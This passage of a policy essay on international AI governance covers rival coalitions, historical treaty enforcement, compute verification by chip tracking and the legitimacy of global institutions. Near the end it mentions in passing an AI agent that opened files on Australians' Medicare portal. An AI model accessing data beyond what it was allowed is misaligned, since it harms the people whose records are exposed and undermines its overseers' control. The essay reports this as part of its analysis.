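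The US government has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI models. Kazakhstan is the only one of its 25 signatories that also belongs to WAICO. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. The US State Department has drafted a letter warning that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Pax Silica's, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express. Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send the letter.

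The threat resembles Nordhaus's penalty but has a different aim. A country joins Nordhaus's club by contributing to the public good, whereas Kazakhstan would stay in Pax Silica by leaving a Chinese organisation, which would not make any country's AI safer. Two clubs that each punish membership of the other could also divide the world into two blocs, with the two leading developers on opposite sides. However, UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* relays an article in which the Chinese ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join.

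### Whom to start with

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that no agreement on restraint can work without the two countries that dominate frontier AI. Two parties can also monitor each other more easily than thirty can. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of most of the treaty, which other states then amended and joined. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* describes the US–Chinese AI dialogue announced in September 2026 as a pragmatic effort to set limits on the rivalry. The drawback of starting with these two is that neither may be willing to stop racing, in which case everyone else would be waiting for nothing.

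Willing middle powers have some leverage and need not wait for the largest powers to act. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use, and American developers want to keep their European customers. Canada and its partners negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China, and most of the world joined. However, five European members began to leave in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. A coalition's restraint lasts only while its members can tolerate what outsiders are doing. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reports that the European Union has already joined Pax Silica, so the largest of these potential founders has ties elsewhere. Such a coalition could achieve a good deal by testing models and funding research, where every contribution adds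 something, but it could not stop a race between two countries outside it.

The case for starting with everyone is that many more countries could eventually host dangerous AI development, and states that helped to write an inspection system will probably cooperate with it more readily than states that received it finished. Xinhua reports that Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The drawback is that universal membership makes strict commitments harder to agree on. Nearly 200 governments could quickly agree to share incident reports, but if they had to agree on a limit for frontier training, the least willing government would set it.

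The strongest option for restraint is to start with the two leading states, provided that others can join later, including any country close to building a frontier model. Both states would set conditions for joining. Judging by the UN Charter of 1945 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these would probably include a veto over penalties and a right to withdraw on short notice. WAICO's restriction to civilian AI suggests they would also want military systems exempted, which might leave out the most dangerous part of the race. A veto over penalties would be more acceptable if it could not block publication of inspectors' findings. Stalin accepted a similar limit in 1945, when he gave up the power to stop the Security Council from discussing a dispute.

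## Enforcement: detecting a breach, judging it and imposing a cost

Publishing inspectors' findings helps only if somebody acts on them. Enforcing a treaty takes three steps: detecting a breach, judging that it is one, and penalizing the state responsible. Suppose a state would gain 1 by cheating. It expects an 80% chance that inspectors will catch it, a 50% chance that the other members will then agree that it broke the treaty, and a penalty of 2 if they do. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats. Perfect inspectors would raise the expected penalty only to 1, which equals the gain. With the original inspectors, a penalty of 3 would raise it to 1.2, enough to deter the state.

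### The League in Manchuria and Ethiopia

Under Article 16 of the League of Nations' Covenant, going to war without first trying the Covenant's procedures for settling disputes counted as an act of war against all the other members. They had to cut off trade and financial dealings with the offending member immediately, and they promised to help one another bear the cost. In 1921 the Assembly softened the article by resolving that each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

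On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. China appealed to the League of Nations three days later. The occupation was obvious, but Japan claimed self-defence, and the League took more than a year to reject the claim. In October the Council voted 13 to 1 for a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw, but Japan's vote was enough to block it. A commission under Lord Lytton, a British peer, reached Manchuria in April 1932, after Japan had set up a puppet state there. The Assembly endorsed the commission's main findings in February 1933 by 42 votes to 1. However, it did not declare that Japan had resorted to war, which was the condition for sanctions under Article 16. Members agreed not to recognise the puppet state and did little else.

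The League judged Italy much faster. Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and four days later the Council found that it had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. Fifty of the Assembly's 54 members soon agreed. From November, most members stopped lending to Italy, selling it arms and buying its goods. They also stopped selling it rubber, tin, several other metals and pack animals, but their list left out oil, coal and steel. They had chosen materials whose supply they largely controlled, because countries outside the embargo could have supplied the rest. Winston Churchill later complained that the list included aluminium, which Italy produced in surplus.

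Oil mattered because Italy produced almost none and needed it for its trucks and aircraft. In February 1936 League experts estimated that an embargo by all members would take effect in about three and a half months if the United States kept its sales at their normal level. If members had imposed one in November with the other sanctions, Italy might have run short by early March. An embargo imposed after the experts reported would probably have come too late, because Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week, though he may have been exaggerating.

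Fear of American competition was only one reason for leaving oil out of the sanctions. The British and French governments wanted Italy's help against Germany and worried that an oil embargo might provoke Mussolini into attacking them. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give him much of Ethiopia. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Many British voters would have gone further. Lopez-Claros and colleagues describe an unofficial ballot in 1934–35 in which about 7 million people supported international military force against aggressors. The League lifted its sanctions in July 1936.

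In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), a history of sanctions between the wars, Nicholas Mulder shows that the League's sanctions hurt Italy. They cut its exports and drained its reserves, but too slowly to affect a war in Ethiopia that lasted seven months. Mulder also stresses how little help Ethiopia received, although Article 16 provided for mutual support. The League refused it a loan. He argues that the threat of sanctions worked on small states, such as Greece when it invaded Bulgaria in 1925, but backfired on large ones. Germany, Italy and Japan tried to protect themselves from a blockade, partly by conquering territory that had the raw materials they lacked.

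### The Security Council with and without a veto

The UN's founders meant the Security Council to have troops as well as the power to impose sanctions. Under Article 43 of the Charter, members would make armed forces available on its call. Lopez-Claros and colleagues trace this idea to the New Commonwealth Society, a British group whose president was Churchill. No state has concluded the special agreement that Article 43 requires, so the Council has to rely on states that volunteer troops.

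When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, two UN military observers had just toured the border and found the South Korean army organised only for defence. This made it hard to claim that the South had attacked first. The UN Security Council declared a breach of the peace the same day and two days later recommended that members help South Korea. Sixteen countries eventually sent combat troops under American command. The Council could act only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it in a dispute over who should hold China's seat. He returned in August and could then veto any further action.

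Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council was willing to protect Iraq. The Council condemned the invasion within a day and banned nearly all trade with Iraq within four. In November it authorised members to use force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

Even after a breach has been detected and judged, a veto in the UN Security Council usually blocks the penalty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, and 141 states then condemned the invasion in the General Assembly.

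A veto can also end detection. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of investigators who had found its ally Syria responsible for an attack with the nerve agent sarin. In 2024 it did the same to the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. AI inspectors would be just as vulnerable if the Council had to renew their mandate every year.

### How the nuclear inspectorate works

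The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves each step to a different group. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the state's accounts against their own counts and measurements. They also seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). If they find a breach, the agency's head refers it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, none with a veto. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply. If it has, the Board can suspend technical help and must report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

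| State | Detection | Judgement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors visited declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War | Board found non-compliance in July 1991 | Sanctions over Kuwait were already in force; inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | Samples taken in 1992 suggested that it had made more plutonium than it declared | April 1993, after it refused access to two suspected waste sites | No UN sanctions until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test |
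| Iran | An exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002 | September 2005, and again in June 2025 | UN sanctions from 2006 to 2016 and again from September 2025; Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025 |

Before 1991, Iraq could pass inspections because inspectors went only where it had declared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. States can choose whether to accept it. In North Korea the inspectors did their job well, but China opposed sanctions and several governments feared a war.

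Good inspections cannot restrain a great power that has already decided to act. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed so that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. However, Russia and China called this invalid, and sanctions do far less damage if two large trading partners ignore them.

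### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Its members had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, later stop exporting the chemicals to those countries, and then stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. These penalties were unusually easy to apply because customs officers only had to know which countries had joined, so nobody needed to prove wrongdoing.

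The treaty is gentler with its members. A committee of ten states reviews cases of non-compliance and usually arranges help. A fund supported by rich countries covers poorer countries' extra costs of complying. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, so inspectors could check the results of the ban without entering factories. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese officials acted. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable into the air. The nearest equivalents are heat and electricity use, which reveal only large sites.

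### Do enforcement clauses work in general?

A few famous cases cannot show whether enforcement clauses usually help. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour, so they converted each result into a z-statistic, which expresses how far the result lies from zero relative to its uncertainty.

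*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, finds that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, but those with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency clauses made no detectable difference. Poirier told Nautilus, a science magazine, that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also seemed to have more impact.

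These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because governments choose which treaties to sign and may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit. A z-statistic also measures the strength of the evidence more than the size of the benefit, and some treaties may have no measured effect because few people have studied them properly. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that treaties without enforcement, outside trade and finance, are unlikely to be worth the effort. Their data support a milder rule, that negotiators should be suspicious of treaties that have no consequences for a breach.

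Transparency may do more to enforce an agreement to slow an AI race than it does to enforce human rights treaties. A government that signs a human rights treaty may gain by breaking it whatever other governments do, so publishing its record changes little. If the AI race is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, then seeing the other side hold back may be enough to keep a government in compliance.

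### Finding the chips

If an AI treaty limited the computation used to train a model, inspectors would first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing ones, and making sure that declared chips are used within the rules.

New chips are the easiest to track. The supply chain relies on a few firms at several stages besides lithography and manufacturing. For example, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and the parties could stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

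Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings housing only 15%. They expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Whether outsiders could find a secret site depends mainly on its size, which the table gives in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

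| Chips at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | Good, by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Low without other information |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; everything fits in a 12-metre container | Very low |

The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the table assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though concealing the larger number would be difficult.

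A treaty with a lower limit on computing operations is much harder to verify, because a site can break it with fewer chips. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. Ten thousand chips would then take nine and a half months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits from 10^24 to 10^27. To break the highest limit in the same time, a site would need 100,000 chips, and outsiders would probably notice it. To break the lowest, it would need only 100.

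### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors also have to know what a declared data centre is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips, which can keep a record of their work
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
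- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Power readings alone can show that chips are busy, but not reliably what they are working on. The readings are more useful when inspectors add up chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors rerun samples of the declared work in a secure facility that both sides trust, and conclude that the declared work used 7 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.2 million are far too few for such a run, unless many sites each contribute a little to it.

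Another method limits what chips can do instead of monitoring them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, for example, 128 chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with other hardware. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

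Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower schemes and interviews could also start with little preparation, but expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. A government that wants an agreement in 2027 should therefore plan on human inspectors with a good deal of access, although governments and companies will like this option least.

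Several independent detection methods are worth having even if each is fairly accurate. If one of 1,000 declared sites is cheating, a test that catches 90% of cheats but flags 2% of honest sites will flag about 20 honest sites, so a flagged site has only a 4% chance of being the cheat. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy flags the same site, the chance rises to 67%, which is still too low for sanctions but high enough to justify sending inspectors.

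Some rules would concern what a model can do, so inspectors would need to test it. A few frontier developers have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff. But rival governments would worry that foreign evaluators might steal the model. If both sides approve a test, secure areas on some chips can already run it without showing either side the other's secrets, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one in use. Even then, a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none, because the evaluators may not have found a way to bring one out.

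### Is AI too much like software to inspect?

Many people think nuclear-style verification is unworkable for AI. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible" technically. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and how easily AI spreads and becomes part of other systems. Verification is easier for uranium, which is scarce and hard to handle, than for files that anyone can copy.

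The usual reply is that large-scale AI still depends on physical resources. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and serving it to millions of users takes many more chips. The IAEA likewise tracks nuclear material rather than knowledge of how to build a bomb, because nobody can build one without the material.

Kozyulin is right about a ban on all AI, because inspectors could not check every phone and office computer. The reply holds for the largest training runs, at least for now, but it is weaker on three points.

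**Copied weights.** Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors who can prevent a new dangerous model by counting chips cannot find a stolen copy of an old one that way. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, which works only if nobody has already taken or published them.

**Falling computation requirements.** Better training methods let the same chips produce a more capable model, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is no more explosive than it was in 1957. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, it would drop a hundredfold in just over four years. A model that now takes 10,000 chips to train could then be trained on 100, and satellites would be little use for detecting it. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, or its members would have to restrict research that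 reduces the computation needed for training.

**Small experiments.** Restricting research is harder than restricting training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers made about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. He lists 28 ways to check on researchers, from whistleblower rewards to reviews of computer code. It helps that only a few tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and that most people obey the law. If AI systems take over the research, though, inspectors will have to look for software that its owners can copy at will.

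A compute-based treaty is most practical while training is expensive. It could make large violations hard to hide for several years, but it probably would not give governments permanent control.

### Judging the breach and making it costly

Most work on verifying AI agreements stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten state that they do not specify what should happen after inspectors find a violation.

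A breach would be easier to judge if obstruction counted as one. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define it that way, as nuclear safeguards do. In 1993 North Korea refused an inspection, so the IAEA's Board could act against it without proving that it had hidden plutonium. An AI treaty could treat locking inspectors out or disabling a camera as a violation. However, the right to inspect is of little use if governments are reluctant to exercise it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has used this power.

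An AI inspectorate would also have to act faster than the IAEA, whose Board took three years after the exposure of Iran's enrichment plant to find against Iran. A developer could train several generations of models in that time. A board that could decide by majority within weeks would help, especially if an accused state had no vote in its own case.

Penalties are the weakest step in enforcement. Inspectors at a monitored site could shut off the power, and members could withhold chips from a country that depends on imports. But the United States and China can veto UN sanctions against themselves, and neither could do much to punish the other except resume the race to develop transformative AI.

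How well that threat deters cheating depends on how soon the other side finds out. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier are monthly, and both states expect the race to be decided within a year. A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 each month until its rival notices, and 1 instead of 3 once both are racing. If detection takes six months, the cheating state gains 6 and then loses 12, so it ends up worse off. If detection takes nine months, it gains 9 and loses only 6.

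## Legitimacy: who has a right to decide, and who accepts the decision

Threatening to resume a race can hold an agreement together, but it has drawbacks. An institution needs fewer such threats if governments, and the people they answer to, accept its right to decide.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is an institution's right to rule, which means that it is morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations, and that those subject to them have a reason to comply even with a rule they think mistaken. Sociological legitimacy is the widespread belief that the institution has this right. An AI inspectorate could deserve support but not get it because a president had convinced voters that it was a foreign plot. It could also be popular among its members while treating everyone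 else unfairly.

Legitimacy is less demanding than justice. People disagree so much about what global justice requires that they could not cooperate if they accepted only institutions they considered fully just, and progress towards justice needs working institutions.

### Consent, legality and results

Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate, though many diplomats treat it as enough. A government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. Even a democracy's consent may be hardly voluntary, since a small country that stayed out of the World Trade Organization would suffer badly. Nor does a democracy's refusal to consent necessarily make an institution illegitimate. A body created to restrain unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected to it.

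Legality is also distinct from legitimacy. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, without the Security Council's authorisation. An independent commission chaired by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham concluded the next year that the campaign had been illegal but legitimate. Russia and China rejected that view, but one can agree with them and still treat the two questions as separate.

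An institution can also be lawful and effective while treating people unacceptably. After the attacks of September 2001, a Security Council committee added a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or appeal to a court. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure against him because it violated his right to be heard, and the following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. An AI body that kept a list of people and companies barred from buying advanced chips would need a similar review process from the start.

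### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Their own test, the Complex Standard, has three parts: democratic consent, three requirements about the institution's conduct, and openness to challenge from outside.

| Requirement | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Do democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support the institution? |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid persistent violations of the least controversial human rights? |
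| Comparative benefit | Does it provide something that no feasible alternative would provide much better? |
| Institutional integrity | Does it follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals? |
| Openness to challenge | Can outsiders get the information they need to dispute its goals, and to dispute whom it answers to? |

The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme failed on integrity. It let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. Neither the Security Council's overseers nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN procedures for preventing this.

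Openness to challenge is the most original part of the standard. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank was highly accountable to its largest donors, even though critics usually complain that international bodies are unaccountable. People therefore need a way to argue about whom an institution should answer to, and they can do this only if it publishes its reasons and gives journalists, legislatures and campaign groups enough information to check them. Secrecy is itself evidence against an institution, because it may be hiding faults that outsiders would find.

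Buchanan and Keohane's standard sets no threshold for legitimacy. They say that an institution's claim is stronger the more of the three requirements about conduct it meets, and the more fully it meets them, so two people could apply the standard honestly to the same AI body and still disagree. Applying it to AI also raises two difficulties. First, an inspectorate would have to keep some of what it learned secret, including working exploits and the details of companies' models. The standard allows this because its presumption in favour of transparency is strong but rebuttable. Second, an agreement on restraint needs China, whose consent, on this account, does not in itself add to the agreement's legitimacy. China's consent may, however, greatly increase the agreement's benefit, which does count towards legitimacy.

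### The League: the equality clause and the mandates

In February 1919 Japan asked the commission drafting the League of Nations Covenant to include a promise of equal treatment regardless of race or nationality. By 11 April Japan had reduced its request to a phrase in the preamble about the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. Eleven of the 17 members present voted for it. President Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it had failed because it faced serious opposition and needed unanimity, although the commission had chosen Geneva as the League's seat by majority vote. The British delegation had opposed the phrase under pressure from Australia's prime minister, William Hughes, who was defending a whites-only immigration policy.

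Japan championed equality partly out of self-interest. *Japan, Race and Equality* (1998), Naoko Shimazu's history of the episode, argues that the Japanese government mainly wanted recognition as a great power. Japan was also suppressing an independence movement in Korea, its colony, that same spring. Whatever Japan's motives, the chairman applied one voting rule to Belgium's objection and another to Britain's, so the League was failing the test of integrity before it was founded.

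The League also claimed authority over people who had never consented to it. Under the mandates system, seven governments ruled former German and Ottoman territories as a "sacred trust" and reported each year to a commission of experts in Geneva. The commission could question officials and publish its findings, but it could not visit a territory or remove the governing power. Inhabitants had to send petitions through the government they were complaining about. In the late 1920s nearly 8,000 Samoan men, most of the adult male population, signed a petition against New Zealand's rule, but the commission sided with New Zealand.

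Susan Pedersen's history of the mandate system, *The Guardians* (2015), finds that it forced the governing powers to justify themselves in public, year after year, but did not make colonial government more humane. Petitioners, journalists and rival governments used the published record against those powers, and empire became harder to defend. The mandates failed almost every part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard except publicity, which turned out to matter most. But publicity took decades to have this effect, which offers little hope to a country that wants a say in how others develop AI during the next few years.

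### The UN: equal votes and permanent seats

Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 129 smallest members could pass an important resolution by a two-thirds majority while representing roughly 8% of the world's population. But the Assembly can only recommend action to states, so the inequality does limited harm.

The problem is more serious in the Security Council because its decisions bind all UN members. Its permanent members are the main victors of 1945, when most of Africa was under colonial rule. Africa now has 54 UN members and no permanent seat. In 2024 the United States said it would support two permanent seats for African countries, but without a veto. Changing the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so each of the states with the most to lose from a fairer Council can block the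 change.

Other UN members have made it more embarrassing for a permanent member of the Security Council to use its veto, without amending the Charter. Since 2022, the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto and invited the member that cast it to explain why. This is the kind of public justification that Buchanan and Keohane ask for.

### What makes people trust an international body

Researchers can measure whether the public thinks an institution is legitimate. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of 35 countries, 58% of people in the median country viewed the UN favourably and 31% unfavourably. Only about one in five Israelis viewed it favourably, which suggests that people judge the UN partly by how it treats their own country.

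Leaders tend to trust international organisations more than the public does. In a 2022 article, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared the two groups' confidence in six organisations, including the UN and the World Health Organization. They used surveys of several hundred leaders and of about 1,200 to 2,600 citizens per country in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Leaders had more confidence than citizens in all six organisations, and the gap appeared in four of the five countries. People who trusted their own national institutions also tended to trust international ones. A diplomat can therefore easily overestimate how much support a new AI body would have at home.

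Experiments can show what causes trust, which surveys of this kind cannot. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021) gave almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States short messages praising or criticising an international organisation. Criticism changed opinion more than praise did, and messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisation itself. In another experiment, in four countries, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg found that fair procedures and good results both made people see an organisation as more legitimate. Reading one message in a survey is very different from following politics for years, but the results suggest that an AI institution could not easily counter a member government's attacks with its own statements.

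### Who is absent from the rooms where states discuss AI

The often-repeated figure of 118 excluded countries comes from the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which in 2024 examined a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the UN. Its co-chairs report in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration* that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. The figure of seven is less striking than it looks, because the sample included a G7 statement and so no more than seven countries could have taken part in everything. The figure of 118 is a fair measure of exclusion and represents about three fifths of the UN's members.

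China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was founded after the advisory body's count, and none of its 38 founders belongs to the G7. If the body repeated its count with WAICO in the sample, no country would have taken part in every effort. At most 36 of the founders could have been among the 118 countries that took part in none, because China and Russia belong to the G20, whose AI principles were in the sample. At least 82 countries would therefore still be outside every effort.

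Governments' interest in AI has grown faster than membership in international AI bodies. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Speaking in that debate gives a country no power over a developer, but the number of statements makes it harder to claim that only a few governments care.

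### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The day after that debate opened, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

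The UN Security Council invited four people to brief it: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Amodei wanted common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Three of the four briefers were company executives, whereas the briefers at the Council's debate a year earlier were the Secretary-General, Bengio and another scientist, Yejin Choi (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

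A former chief of staff of the OECD complained in IPS Journal that Bengio was the only guest from outside the industry. Apart from the representatives of member states, no women and nobody from the global South or civil society spoke. The Council could have invited the panel's other co-chair, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The critic also objected to the subject, because a body limited to peace and security could not discuss jobs, inequality or online abuse of women, which already affect people's lives.

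The exception for member states matters because Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the same meeting that developing countries must not merely receive standards that they had little part in shaping (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)). Delangue runs a company, but that company was also the victim of the summer's best-known AI incident. The more damaging part of the criticism is that some people had no representative of any kind. Workers, patients and internet users had to rely on their governments, and most governments were not at the meeting. The selection of guests was defensible for a briefing, where the Council wanted information that companies hold, but it would be a poor model for a body that takes decisions.

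### The American objection

At the meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said his government rejected outright any "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, the administration's new name for AI (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He had told the Council much the same in September 2025. He supported dialogue and sharing good practice, but thought discussions at the UN must not drift towards global governance.

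This argument is partly about economic growth, but it is also about legitimacy. Kratsios said that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and told other governments to "do the same for your people". On this view, the right to regulate comes from an electorate that can vote its lawmakers out, and a global regulator has no such electorate. He also made a claim about competence, saying "You cannot govern technology you do not understand" (quoted in The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

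Buchanan and Keohane would accept much of this. They think there is no global public capable of running a world democracy, and that each extra link between voters and officials weakens popular control. But they also think democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners. For example, Australians could not vote for the American officials responsible for overseeing the company whose AI agent opened files on their Medicare portal. Australia's parliament can pass laws for Australia, but it cannot send inspectors to a laboratory in California. If every country regulates only for its own people, nobody is accountable to people harmed from abroad.

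The argument also allows for treaties. If the Senate approved an inspection agreement with China, the American people's representatives would have made the rule, which is what Kratsios asks for. His point about competence is mostly a reason to hire experts. His argument does rule out a body that could impose new duties on the United States after it had joined, and Republican senators raised that objection to the League of Nations in 1919. An AI institution could meet the objection by letting inspectors find facts but requiring member states to ratify new limits, though it would then adapt slowly.

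Amandeep Gill, a UN official, replied to the 2025 version of the speech that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN was only providing a place to cooperate (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). That is accurate for the UN's present AI bodies, but it doesn't address the worry of an American who fears what supporters of stronger bodies want next.

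Other governments made rival claims about who should decide. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and accused certain major powers of seeking digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Xinhua reports that Russia's deputy representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and only governments to take part in the dialogue. That is close to the American position on sovereignty, except that it would exclude companies from the dialogue.

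### Three ways to count votes

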